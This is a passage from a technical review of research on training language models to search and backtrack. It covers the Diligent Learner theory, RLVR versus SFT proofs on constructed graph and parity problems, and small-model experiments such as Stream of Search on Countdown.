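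5. If a search succeeds, turn the steps on its successful path into examples of good steps, and its dead ends into examples of backtracking to that path. If it fails, turn every dead end into an example of backtracking to the point before the candidate.
6. Fine-tune again and repeat from step 4, until the model starts from the problem alone.

Suppose the training set contains the textbook proof modulo 3, which leaves out any failed attempts. In a later round, the model is given the problem and the decision to compare remainders, and has to choose k. If it chooses 3, its search reaches the contradiction. If it chooses 2 and gets stuck, the dead ends become training examples of returning to the choice of k. In the last round, the model is given only the problem, and any failed attempt to compare sizes becomes an example of returning to the start.

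The limit on each search in step 4 keeps training tractable, because a search from a hopeless candidate could otherwise grow exponentially. It also introduces a bias, because it depends on the length of the printed solution. A candidate that leads to a valid but much longer solution may count as a failure, and the model then learns to abandon it.

Like expert iteration in Hex, the method alternates between searching and imitating what the search found. Xi and colleagues' R³ method (2024) also trains backwards from the ends of solutions, but it uses reinforcement learning and does not explicitly teach backtracking.

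### How large the tree becomes

The central result is a lemma about the trained model. Let T_max be a limit longer than any correct solution, at which the model must backtrack. Choose a δ below ½, and set

B = ⌈ln(T_max/δ)/γ⌉ and ε = γδ/(2T_max),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The model may make at most B attempts at the next step from any point. The lemma assumes that:

- the next step is γ-correct for all but a fraction ε of the correct, unfinished chains that the model produces
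- the model backtracks to exactly the right step for all but a fraction ε of its failed chains

The model then reaches a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4δ, and backtracks at most (B − 1)(T_max − 1) times.

For example, if T_max = 50, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, then T_max/δ is 1,000, whose natural logarithm is about 6.91, so B is 35. The model succeeds at least 80% of the time and backtracks at most 34 × 49 = 1,666 times. Without backtracking, its chance of getting 50 steps right in a row would be 0.2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵.

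With reliable backtracking, the model can get each step right before moving to the next, so the total number of attempts is the sum of the attempts at each step rather than their product. Doubling T_max to 100 raises the maximum number of backtracks to 3,762, while the chance of success without backtracking falls to about 10⁻⁷⁰.

Both guarantees are conservative. The chance that all 35 attempts at one step fail is 0.8³⁵, or about 0.0004, which adds up to 2% over 50 steps. Backtracking errors add about 2.5%, so the formula in the proof gives a success rate of about 96%. The model fails an average of four times per step, or about 200 times in total. But each failed attempt may continue to the length limit before the model gives up, which would waste about 4,900 steps on average.

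The least realistic requirement is the accuracy of backtracking. In this example ε is 0.0001, so the model may return to the wrong step at most once in 10,000 failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say, without giving a full proof, that they can relax this limit considerably for errors where the model doesn't go back far enough. The model is then still in a bad branch, but it will fail again and have another chance to leave. These errors can be fairly common, and they increase the number of backtracks only by a constant factor. Errors where the model goes back too far must stay rare, because it loses good steps and has to find them again. A designer should therefore prefer a model that goes back too little to one that goes back too far.

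### If good steps become rarer with depth

All of this depends on γ staying the same throughout the solution. Without that, the average number of attempts at a single step could grow in very different ways:

| Chance of a good step | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 divided by the depth | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 at first, halving every ten steps | 160 | 5,120 | 5.2 million |

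In the second case, the search takes more computation but may still be practical. In the third, the computation grows exponentially, which is what the Diligent Learner is supposed to prevent. The backtracking requirement also gets stricter, because ε is proportional to γ. By step 50 in the third case, the model could make at most one backtracking error in 320,000.

A single difficult step can cause the same problem, because the γ in the lemma has to hold at every step. In the Olympiad problem about the rotating line, the difficult step is choosing the starting line. If a model proposed the right choice once in a million attempts, it would need a limit of about seven million attempts to meet the lemma's guarantee with the same T_max and δ, however easy the other steps were.

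Dividing a solution into smaller steps can raise γ, but it also makes the solution longer, and it may not make the crucial idea any easier to find. The theorem assumes a constant γ, and only experiments can show whether real models have one.

### Whether science meets the conditions

The Diligent Learner needs a reliable validator during training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that a model can learn to be one, and refer to their earlier work with colleagues, *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (2024), for the details. That paper addresses how errors compound over a long chain. Its method splits a problem into parts and tests a candidate solution to each part on enough examples to limit its error.

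Relatively few tests can be enough to expose a faulty program. One that gives wrong answers on at least 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. This works well for software, where a computer can run thousands of tests, provided that something can judge each output. Validation is easier still in formal mathematics, because a proof checker examines every step. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a way to split the problem into suitable parts, and what can serve as a validator depends on the field. For a claim about how a disease develops, tests are slow, and the conditions a laboratory can create may not represent the ones that matter.

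Training also needs many checks. If each search in step 4 may produce one branch for every remaining step, a single 50-step golden path leads to as many as 43,000 branches when B is 35. Not every branch ends in a proposed solution, but a laboratory couldn't test even a small fraction of them. A long search also gives an imperfect validator many opportunities to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts one in a thousand bad solutions, and the search submits a thousand, the chance that it accepts at least one is 63%.

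The supply of golden paths is another difficulty. A PAC guarantee applies to new problems from the same source as the training examples. Training on textbook exercises could therefore prepare a model for similar exercises, but a research problem may need a step that no published solution contains, and γ could be close to zero at that step. Under ordinary PAC bounds, an ε of 0.0001 also implies roughly 10,000 examples or more. The model's exploration adds many examples, but they all come from the same original problems. School mathematics has plenty of worked solutions, but a specialised research field may have very few that run to 50 steps.

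The length limit looks less restrictive, because raising T_max from 50 to 500 increases B only from 35 to 47. The maximum number of backtracks is then about 23,000. The training method has a stricter limit, because teaching the model to search over the last 50 steps of a solution requires golden paths of more than 50 steps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua hope that such systems will eventually build deeper and broader trees than people can. The theorem covers only solutions no longer than those in the training set, so the case for greater depth needs a further argument. Greater breadth is more plausible, because the alternatives come from the model's own attempts.

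Finally, the assumption about hindsight suits mathematics better than experimental science. A stuck calculation usually contains the evidence of what went wrong, which an unexpected experimental result often lacks. Training on failed chains can't teach a model where to return if the chains don't contain that information.

### Why the theorem does not make trees necessary

The theorem gives sufficient conditions under which a model trained to build trees can succeed, but it does not rule out success by other methods. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue separately that SFT, RLVR and other existing methods fail on problems constructed to show those failures, but these results cover only particular methods. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* takes a more favourable view of RLVR.

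A model with good enough judgement would hardly need a tree. By the lemma's arithmetic, a model that never backtracks completes 50 steps 61% of the time if each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and 95% of the time if that probability is 0.999. Whether deep search is necessary therefore depends partly on how far experience can improve judgement.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, offer a theory of how much experience can help. They consider tasks where a solver can check any proposed answer. With unlimited time, the solver could try every possible answer until one passes, so learning matters only because it reduces the time needed.

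Their starting point is a result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff about a universal solver, which can handle any task of this kind. It tries out programs and gives the shorter ones more time. If A is the best program for a task, the universal solver's time on a problem x satisfies

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x),

where T_A(x) is the time that A takes and ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. For a program of 100 bits, the factor 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, which makes the solver useless in practice. But suppose that the solver has seen related problems, and can describe A in 30 bits by reusing parts of earlier solutions. The factor is now 2³⁰, or about a billion. Experience has made the search 2⁷⁰ times faster without changing the task.

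Achille and Soatto extend this reasoning to language models that write chains of thought. They prove that the greatest possible speed-up from a dataset D in finding a solution h is

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the information that the solution and the data share. More precisely, it is the number of bits by which having the data shortens the shortest description of the solution. Each shared bit can halve the search time.

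They also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the complexity of the process that produced the data. Examples from a simple process soon stop being useful. A million worked long multiplications, for instance, teach little more than long multiplication. For the benefits to keep growing, the source of the data must be very complex, and Achille and Soatto adopt a conjecture that human writing is like this. On that assumption, training on n tokens gives

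log(speed-up) = T^β − βT/n^(1−β),

where T is the length of the solution's chain of thought and β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. To see how it behaves, take β = 0.5 and T = 10,000, and count in bits. The most that any amount of data could save is 100 bits. A million training tokens save 95 and a hundred million save 99.5, so additional data soon makes little difference. Longer solutions can benefit more in total, but the saving per token is smaller. If the difficulty of finding a solution grows in proportion to its length, learning will leave more and more of the work to search.

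These results describe the best solver that could exist for a given dataset. They don't guarantee that SFT or RLVR will find it, and no general procedure can compute the shortest description that the theory relies on. They do show that search and learned knowledge are partly interchangeable, as they were in Jones's experiments with Hex.

Achille and Soatto also consider tasks where answers get a graded score and the solver must decide when to stop. If the solver can't predict whether more effort will improve its score, tree search is the best strategy in the worst case. If it can, it can use the solution to Pandora's box problem, an economics problem in which each box has an uncertain prize and a cost to open. The solution is a rule for choosing which box to open next and when to stop. Good forecasts can therefore let the solver explore the tree more selectively.

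Early evidence on language models also suggested that the main benefit of learning to search was speed. In January 2025, Xiang and colleagues concluded that in-context search could make reasoning considerably more efficient, but they found only weak evidence that it let models discover new methods for problems they previously could not solve. With enough compute, sampling many separate solutions and taking the most common answer could do better than in-context search, although it used more compute.

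### Whether anyone has tested it

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support the Diligent Learner with proofs and constructed problems. They acknowledge that its practical value in natural domains is unproven, and they describe scaling it to large models and testing its assumptions on real solutions as a key challenge.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the answer. Their paper gives their affiliation as AA-I, pronounced "Double AI" according to Ynet's *Amnon Shashua’s new AI startup on track to become a unicorn*. The company is now called doubleAI, with Shashua as chief executive and Shalev-Shwartz as chief technology officer (Schweiger, 2026, *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code*). It had raised $221 million by the time of Globes' *Nvidia joins $200m round raised by Shashua’s AI startup*, which describes its work as AI agents and expert language models for fields such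 as physics, mathematics and the life sciences.

In March 2026, doubleAI announced a system called WarpSpeed, which had rewritten cuGraph, an Nvidia library for analysing networks of data on graphics processors. The company said the new code ran 3.6 times faster on average than the version human experts had refined over about a decade. It credited the result to "Diligent Learning" and to PAC reasoning, which it used to generate difficult test inputs and judge whether the outputs were correct.

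The result is impressive if it holds up, and the code is public, so others can measure its speed. It is much weaker evidence for the Diligent Learner itself. The announcement includes no comparison with the same system trained differently, or description of how closely the "Diligent Learning" in WarpSpeed follows the published algorithm. Software optimisation is also a favourable test, because a computer can quickly run and time each candidate program.

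## Proofs about what standard training can and cannot learn

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua constructed two problems to show that SFT, RLVR and common forms of external search can fail where the Diligent Learner succeeds. Other theorists have proved that RLVR can teach a model to backtrack, or to follow a long chain, by rewarding only the final answer. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the model can already do when training begins.

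### What a model can compute and what training finds

A network's expressivity is the range of computations it could carry out with some setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Learnability is whether training finds a setting that carries out a given computation. A model can fail for lack of either, and the remedies differ.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a limit on expressivity. The model sees the links of two separate chains of points, in any order, and a starting point on one of them, and must name the last point of that chain. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this reliably for chains of every length if it must answer immediately. A layer can compare many links in parallel, but following a chain means using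 the result of one lookup to make the next, and a fixed number of layers limits the number of rounds. Letting the model write a fixed number of intermediate steps doesn't help either.

If the written chain can grow with the problem, the limit disappears and a single-layer transformer is enough. Nwadike and colleagues cite a more general result by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised transformer that writes t tokens can simulate any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This result does not establish whether training would ever produce the weights for such a computation.

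Both SFT and RLVR rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small amount in the direction that most improves the score. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the number of steps gradient descent needs to learn even a simplified form of multiplication grows exponentially with the number of digits if the model must give the result without showing its working. The simplified task asks for one digit of the product, ignores carrying, and uses an unknown ordering of the digits. The changes to the weights are almost identical for most orderings, so they provide too little information to identify the right one. Models do learn multiplication from examples that show the working.

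### The parity chain

In their first construction, the solution begins with a very hard step. The input is a row of 2n numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and the solution uses a hidden half of them. It starts with the product of those n numbers. Each later step multiplies the previous result by a different one of the n numbers, which cancels that number because its square is 1. After n − 4 of these steps, only four numbers remain, and their product is the answer.

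A single pass could compute the opening product. A network with few layers can count how many of the relevant numbers are −1 and check whether the count is even. But gradient descent takes exponentially many steps to discover which numbers are relevant, because a nearly correct guess earns no credit. If the model has 49 of 50 relevant numbers right, its product still agrees with the true one exactly half the time, just as it would with a random selection. With 100 numbers in the row, there are about 10²⁹ possible selections. (Ordinary algebra can identify the right one from little more than a hundred examples, so the data do contain the information.)

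The later steps are easy because each depends only on the previous result and one number from the row. During SFT the model always sees the correct previous result, so it soon learns every step except the first, and its predictions of the final answer look almost perfect. When it generates its own answer, it has to rely on its own first step, which is wrong half the time. A wrong sign there reverses every later sign, so about half the answers are wrong.

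Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this distribution drift, because after its own mistake the model is in a situation that never appeared in training. The written chain also contributes to the failure. The answer is a product of only four numbers, which a model could learn to compute directly from the input. Instead, it learns to copy the pattern from the previous step, which is simpler and always works on the training data.

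They then run n of these problems side by side, each with its own hidden selection. The model has to guess n opening signs, so its chance of a fully correct answer falls to about 2⁻ⁿ. They state that the Diligent Learner still succeeds. However, they write all n guesses as one reasoning step, which also has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being right, and their theorem requires that this chance not shrink as n grows. The claim works if each guess counts as a separate step, because the learner can then finish the chain, see which of the n answers is wrong, and return to the guess behind it.

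### The two-row graph

The other construction is closer to what people mean by search. It is a map with an upper row of points, a₀ to aₙ, and a lower row, b₀ to bₙ. A path may start at a₀ or b₀ and moves one column to the right at each step. Only aₙ leads to the exit. At even-numbered steps, the path stays in its row, and the move has weight 0. At odd-numbered steps, it can stay or cross to the other row, and a bit of the input determines the weights. If the bit is 1, staying has weight 0 and crossing has weight 1; if it is 0, the weights are swapped. The task is to write out the path with the lowest total weight.

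Take n = 4. Steps 1 and 3 are the odd ones, so two bits decide everything. Suppose they are 1 and 0, and follow the free edges from each starting point:

- Upper row: a₀ → a₁ → a₂ → b₃ → b₄, which is a dead end.
- Lower row: b₀ → b₁ → b₂ → a₃ → a₄ → exit, at a total cost of zero.

The lower row is the right choice, but nothing about the first three steps of the upper path looks wrong. In general, the path should start in the upper row if an even number of the deciding bits are 0 and in the lower row otherwise, so changing any one of them changes the answer. The model sees only the row of bits and must learn from examples which bit controls which step, so gradient descent again needs exponentially many steps to learn which row to start in. The model quickly learns to take the free edge for the rest of the path. After training, it therefore starts in the wrong row about half the time and follows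 the free edges to a dead end.

If the exit of each graph leads to the start of another, a model that never goes back has to guess right in every graph. With n graphs, its chance of success is about 2⁻ⁿ, or roughly one in a million for 20 graphs. A model that returns to the start of the current graph whenever it reaches a dead end needs about one return per graph on average. Unlike the parity chain, the graph has no simple formula that gives the whole answer from the input, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute this failure to a lack of search.

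The graph still doesn't show that search is necessary. Each point has exactly one free edge leading into it, so a solver who starts from the exit and works backwards never has to choose. In the example, the exit leads back to a₄, a₃, b₂, b₁ and b₀. A running count of the deciding zeros would work too. Search is needed only if the solver must write the path from left to right and commit to a row before doing any other work. Many textbook proofs, such as the solution to the Olympiad problem about the rotating line, impose this kind of order on a reader. The construction is good evidence about the difficulty of imitating solutions in their printed order.

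Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had already described the same difficulty with a simpler graph in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. Several arms extend from a central point, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Only the choice of arm is hard. During training, the model always sees the correct beginning of the path, so it can predict the later steps by following the links. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Once the model has learned the shortcut, training no longer pushes it to learn to trace the path back from the endpoint, which would reveal the right arm, and even unlimited data wouldn't change this.

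Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three models: a fine-tuned GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), a smaller version trained from scratch, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), all three failed to beat chance even with two arms and a path length of five. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the earlier correct steps during training so that the model couldn't follow along, but this worked only sometimes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) distinguishes the loss of training signal for the hard opening step from exposure bias, in which errors cascade because the model must build on its own predictions. Both problems occur in the two-row graph, and imitating the later steps more accurately would fix neither.

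### Why rewards and tree search may not help

RLVR lets the model learn from its own attempts, which should in principle expose it to dead ends. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua object that RLVR works only if some attempts succeed. If the model makes a batch of B attempts at a problem, and each has a chance of success far below 1/B, all of them will usually fail and the model will learn nothing. For 20 joined graphs and 64 attempts, only about one batch in 16,000 would contain a success.

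Training backwards from the end of each solution, as in Xi and colleagues' R³ method, lets the model succeed often enough to learn the easy steps. But when it reaches the opening choice, half of its attempts lead to a dead end it has never seen, and the examples it learned from don't show a way out. Rewarding the other half shows only which row was right for each input, so each success is just one more example of the parity problem. The model could still learn to backtrack if it happened to return to the right place and then finished correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua see no good reason to expect this to emerge spontaneously, but that is a judgement about what models are likely to try, and they don't prove it.

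They also don't think a designer can easily reward backtracking directly. The training program would need to detect when the model has left the known solution, but a step that looks different may be the same argument in other words. Rewarding every backtrack could also teach the model to give up too early.

Their case against external search is that the program can't tell good branches from bad ones soon enough:

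- The breadth-first form of Tree of Thoughts compares unfinished branches. In the joined parity chains, right and wrong openings look equally promising for many steps, so the program would have to keep exponentially many. Yao and colleagues tested this form on trees only two or three steps deep.
- The depth-first form goes back one step at a time, so it reaches an early mistake only after trying alternatives to all the later steps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that this also takes exponential time on the joined parity chains.
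- Monte Carlo tree search learns where to look from attempts that reach a correct answer, and almost none do.

Some of these objections apply to the two-row graph more than others. If the model proposes only free edges, each point along a row has only one continuation. A depth-first program that steps back from a dead end would therefore find nothing else to try until it reached the start of the current graph, where it needs to be. Learned backtracking is faster on this graph but not essential.

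### A proof that RLVR learns to backtrack

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Stanley Wei and Juno Kim study a different graph. A path leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch passes through K "diamonds", which are pairs of points joined by L parallel edges, and ends in a leaf. The model has to reach one particular leaf, the target.

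The model is much simpler than a language model. It chooses its next edge using only its current edge and direction of travel, so its choice doesn't depend on which leaf is the target. The best it can do is follow a branch to the end, return to the fork if the leaf was wrong, and pick a branch again. Pretraining teaches it which edges leave each point, and it is equally likely to take any of them, including the one it has just used.

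SFT then trains the model on shortest paths to the targets. The model learns to keep going forwards, but its behaviour when travelling backwards does not change, because the examples never go backwards. This makes a wrong branch very hard to leave. With L = 5, a model on its way back crosses a diamond with probability 5/6, but then continues towards the fork with probability only 1/6, because five of the six edges lead back across the diamond. Whenever it turns round, it now goes forwards all the way to the leaf again.

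In RLVR, an attempt scores 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step. Long detours into wrong branches lower the score, so training strengthens the moves that shorten them. Wei and Kim prove that the model eventually learns to keep going in its current direction, whether forwards or backwards. The expected time to find the target is then proportional to WK, compared with W·Lᴷ after SFT.

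They ran the RLVR version with 15 branches, 15 diamonds per branch and L = 5, and the average time fell to about 900 steps. For the same graph, their formula for SFT gives about 31 trillion steps to leave a single wrong branch. Training on perfect solutions makes the model far worse at the task than the base model, which wanders in both directions and so averages about 50,000 steps, according to a standard formula for random walks.

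The reward in RLVR can favour the wrong move at first, because a model facing backwards in the middle of a branch may be returning from a wrong leaf or may have turned round by accident on the way to the right one. As accidental turns become rarer, facing backwards becomes a reliable sign that the branch has failed, and the reward starts to favour going back.

For simplicity, Wei and Kim assume that pretraining has converged almost perfectly and that each training update uses the exact average over all possible attempts. They also assume that the update uses only the direction of each change to a weight, not its size. Their theorem shows that the model RLVR produces needs far fewer steps, but not that RLVR needs much less training than SFT, because it establishes only that training finishes in finite time and gives no rate.

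The assumption that matters most for the dispute is that each attempt continues until it reaches the target. Every attempt therefore succeeds, and scores differ because some attempts take longer. This avoids the problem of a batch in which every attempt fails. Wei and Kim expect similar results if attempts have a length limit, but they don't prove it.

The backtracking is also easy. The only real decision is at the fork, so the model never has to determine how far back to go. It keeps no record of which branches it has tried and may re-enter the one it has just left.

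Two further results in the paper narrow the conclusion about SFT. If a separate program stops the model from using the same edge twice in the same direction, the SFT model's time falls from exponential to WKL, only L times longer than RLVR's. And if SFT uses attempts written by the RLVR model, including the wrong branches and returns, the new model backtracks as efficiently as the RLVR model. So on this task SFT fails because of what its examples leave out, and either better examples or a simple external memory removes most of the slowdown.

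### Why easy problems matter

Ran-Milo and colleagues studied RLVR on their problem of two chains, using a simplified one-layer transformer. The model moves from point to point until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward if that end is the right one. They assume the model starts with a slight preference for following links forwards over going backwards, and some chance of jumping to the other chain.

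If a fixed share c of the training problems start close to the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the links in order. The training time needed to reduce the chance of a wrong move at any step to ε is at most proportional to n²/(cε²), where n is the length of the chains. The model can then follow the links from starting points at any distance from the end. If every training problem is long, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

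This failure has a different cause from the one Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe. There are only two possible endings, so about half the attempts at a long problem succeed by luck. The scores therefore do vary, but they contain almost no information about which moves were good. Suppose the model strays to some unrelated point in 10% of its moves. It completes three moves without straying 73% of the time, so success on a short problem is a fair sign of good moves. For 50 moves the figure falls to about 0.5%, so nearly all its successes on a long problem are due to luck.

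Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model. Each problem was a set of equations that define variables in terms of one another, and the model had to find the value of one variable. They varied the difficulty of the training problems and tested every version on problems of level 15:

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
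| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model that never trained above level 10 did much better on the hard problems than the one that trained only on hard problems. Easy problems still helped substantially when the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same, so variety alone doesn't explain the difference. Training only on very easy problems failed too.

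On a version where the relevant variables form a single line, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the line back from the target and then calculating forwards. The model had learned this orderly method from reward for the answer alone. But neither task requires the model to abandon a branch, so these results are stronger evidence that RLVR can teach long procedures than that it can teach deep search.

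### From constructed problems to pretrained models

The disagreement over RLVR largely comes down to how the model behaves before RLVR begins:

| Problem | Model before RLVR | Successful attempts | Outcome of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined two-row graphs | Never goes back | About 2⁻ⁿ | Almost no signal |
| Fork with diamonds | Turns back at random | All, eventually | Learns to go back efficiently |
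| Two chains, some short | Slightly prefers forward moves | Half or more | Learns to follow the chain |
| Two chains, all long | Slightly prefers forward moves | About half | Almost no change for exponential time |

A small initial tendency to go back could change the result for the two-row graph. Suppose the model responds to 1% of dead ends by returning to the start and taking the other row. In a batch of 64 attempts at a single graph, about 32 reach the dead end, and the chance that at least one of them recovers is about 27%. When one does, it gets a positive score and the other 31 get negative scores, so training makes going back more likely. The same 1% tendency hardly helps with 20 joined graphs, where the chance of success is still close to one in a million. But if practice on single graphs first raises the recovery rate to 90%, the model succeeds on 20 joined graphs about 36% of the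 time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument depends on the initial rate being practically zero and on the model having no short problems to practise on.

A rate of zero is a reasonable assumption for a network trained only on perfect paths through graphs. It is less plausible for a language model whose pretraining text includes forum discussions, lecture transcripts and other writing in which people notice mistakes and start again. It is unclear whether these models return to the *right* step when they start again, and how quickly that ability declines as the mistake gets further back.

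Parity problems are also unusually hard to learn, because getting 49 of 50 parts right is no better than getting none. Many scientific problems do offer hints along the way. In the proof about a² + b² = 6c², the coefficient 6 suggests which remainders to try, and a chemist can learn something about related molecules from a drug that works weakly. If useful hints are common, a model can learn to make better opening choices, and SFT would do better than the constructions suggest. Some scientific problems may still give no evidence until late, and the proofs imply that good examples of finished work will help least with those.

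Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model avoids this failure. GPT-2 was pretrained, and it still failed Bachmann and Nagarajan's test after fine-tuning. That is weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-2 is small and old, and the test required it to start writing the path immediately. A modern reasoning model can write notes first, which would let it trace the path backwards from the endpoint. Writing notes first would also make a two-row graph easy if the prompt listed its edges.

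The positive proofs are no closer to real science. A model given only its current edge has little in common with one given a whole research problem, and all the difficulty in Wei and Kim's graph comes from one decision. Wei and Kim, like Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, chose problems that isolate the effect they wanted to study. Such a construction can refute a claim that a method always works or never works, but it can't show how often the method works on problems people care about.

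The two groups agree that SFT on finished solutions does not teach a model how to leave a wrong branch. For pretrained models, none of these proofs rules out combining SFT on written-out searches with reinforcement learning, as Xiang and colleagues propose.

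## Small models trained to search

None of these proofs shows how an ordinary network behaves when trained to search. Small artificial tasks are useful for testing this because researchers write the training data themselves and know the whole search tree. They can change one feature of the examples, such as giving them with or without mistakes, and measure the effect.

### Finding a path through a graph

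Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. The network receives a starting point, a goal and a list of the graph's one-way links in random order. It must output the next point on a path to the goal without generating intermediate steps first, so any search has to happen inside the network.

The same task can take the form of a proof. Suppose all mammals are warm-blooded and have fur, warm-blooded animals can shiver, and animals with fur shed it. Alice is a mammal, and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. "Alice is warm-blooded" and "Alice has fur" are both valid first steps, and a solver has to look two steps ahead to see which leads to the goal. Saparov and colleagues call this distance the lookahead. It is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because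 a solver can also identify the correct branch by ruling out all the others.

Whether the network learned to search depended on its training graphs. In randomly generated graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values become exponentially rarer. A six-layer network trained on 883 million random graphs, with up to 41 points each, did badly even at a lookahead of five. The same kind of network, trained on graphs that contained every lookahead equally often and offered no shortcuts, was almost perfect up to a lookahead of 20, the largest that fitted in its input. If ordinary text resembles the random graphs, with many short inferences and few long ones, even a huge amount of it may teach a model little about looking far ahead.

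The researchers changed the successful network's internal connections one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. For each point, the network keeps a record of the other points it can reach. If A can reach B, the next layer adds B's record to A's, and it does this for all the points at once, so the distance covered can double with every layer. This method accounted for almost all the answers they examined from the trained networks, and they found no sign of it in an untrained one. It is a real search, but it involves no backtracking because the network doesn't choose one branch to follow.

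Larger graphs were much harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network 14 times for each graph size, with different random starting weights and 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that succeeded fell almost to zero. Eight layers were enough in principle, since doubling the search distance at each layer covers 256 steps and these graphs had only a few dozen points. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks reached a partial solution sooner but were no more likely to progress to a full one.

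Writing out the search steps helped only partly. In one version, the network received the record of a depth-first search so far and had to predict the next point in the graph to visit, including after a dead end. A three-layer network could learn this at every graph size tested, but training still got harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but used more computation overall.

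Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not teach future transformers to solve this task, though they acknowledge that much larger models, a gradual curriculum or a different architecture might succeed. Their conclusion goes beyond what the experiments show, because the networks were tiny by the standards of language models and had no pretraining.

Some failures of this kind also come from the training examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the related task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across, or 27 steps for three layers. The transformer learns the correct algorithm from training graphs within that limit, but larger graphs lead it to learn a crude shortcut based on how many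 links each point has. When the researchers removed the larger graphs from the training data, standard transformers learned the correct algorithm too.

### Training on mistakes

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model to write out its search, mistakes included. They used the number puzzle Countdown. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in the same format, where the solver must make 10 using 2, 3 and 5 once each. A depth-first search goes as follows:

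- 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10
  - 3 + 10 = 13, not the target
  - 10 − 3 = 7, not the target
- 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6
  - 5 + 6 = 11, not the target
  - 6 − 5 = 1, not the target
- 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5
  - 5 + 5 = 10, solved

In the training data, this tree is a single string of text that lists each operation and the numbers that remain, marks results that miss the target, and gives the label of the earlier position the search returns to. A clean solution contains only 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

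Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 problems with four starting numbers and targets from 10 to 100. Twelve simple search programs produced the traces. Some searched breadth-first and others depth-first, and all used rules of thumb such as preferring positions where the remaining numbers add up to nearly the target. The programs were deliberately imperfect, and only 57% of their traces reached a solution. The researchers trained one 250-million-parameter model on the traces and another of the same size, for the same number of steps, on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems.

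On new sets of numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.3% of problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on clean solutions, even though the clean training data contained far more correct solutions. This is direct evidence that leaving failed attempts out of the training data can make a model worse at solving problems.

Part of the advantage of the model trained on traces may come from having more attempts. It could write up to 4,096 tokens per problem and try many combinations, and its answer counted as correct if a solution appeared anywhere in the text. The other model had to give one solution in a few lines. A test that let both models write the same amount of text would separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of training on traces. The model trained on traces also did slightly worse than the average of the programs it imitated. Its task was harder because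 it had to do its own arithmetic, and it made about two errors per trace.

Xiang and colleagues review similar experiments in other settings. Lehnert and colleagues trained models to find routes through mazes, some from the solution alone and others from a written record of the search. In small mazes, models that wrote only the route did about as well as smaller models that wrote the search first. The advantage of writing the search grew with maze size, as one would expect if the network can do short searches internally but not longer ones.

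Tian Ye and colleagues trained a model of 124 million parameters on simple mathematics problems. They inserted wrong steps into the training solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step. When they inserted wrong steps at a rate of 50%, accuracy on hard problems rose from 78% to 94%. However, the correction always came immediately after the mistake. A model could learn to make such corrections without learning to recognise a bad choice several steps later or to decide how far back to go.

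### Problems that defeated the search programs

A model that imitates search programs might never outperform them. To see whether practice would help, Gandhi and colleagues trained the model further in two ways. In a form of expert iteration, the model wrote 100,000 correct traces, trained on them and repeated the process. In reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for correct and short traces. Accuracy on new problems rose by about 5 percentage points with the first method and about 6 with the second, and the models made fewer arithmetic errors and found solutions sooner.

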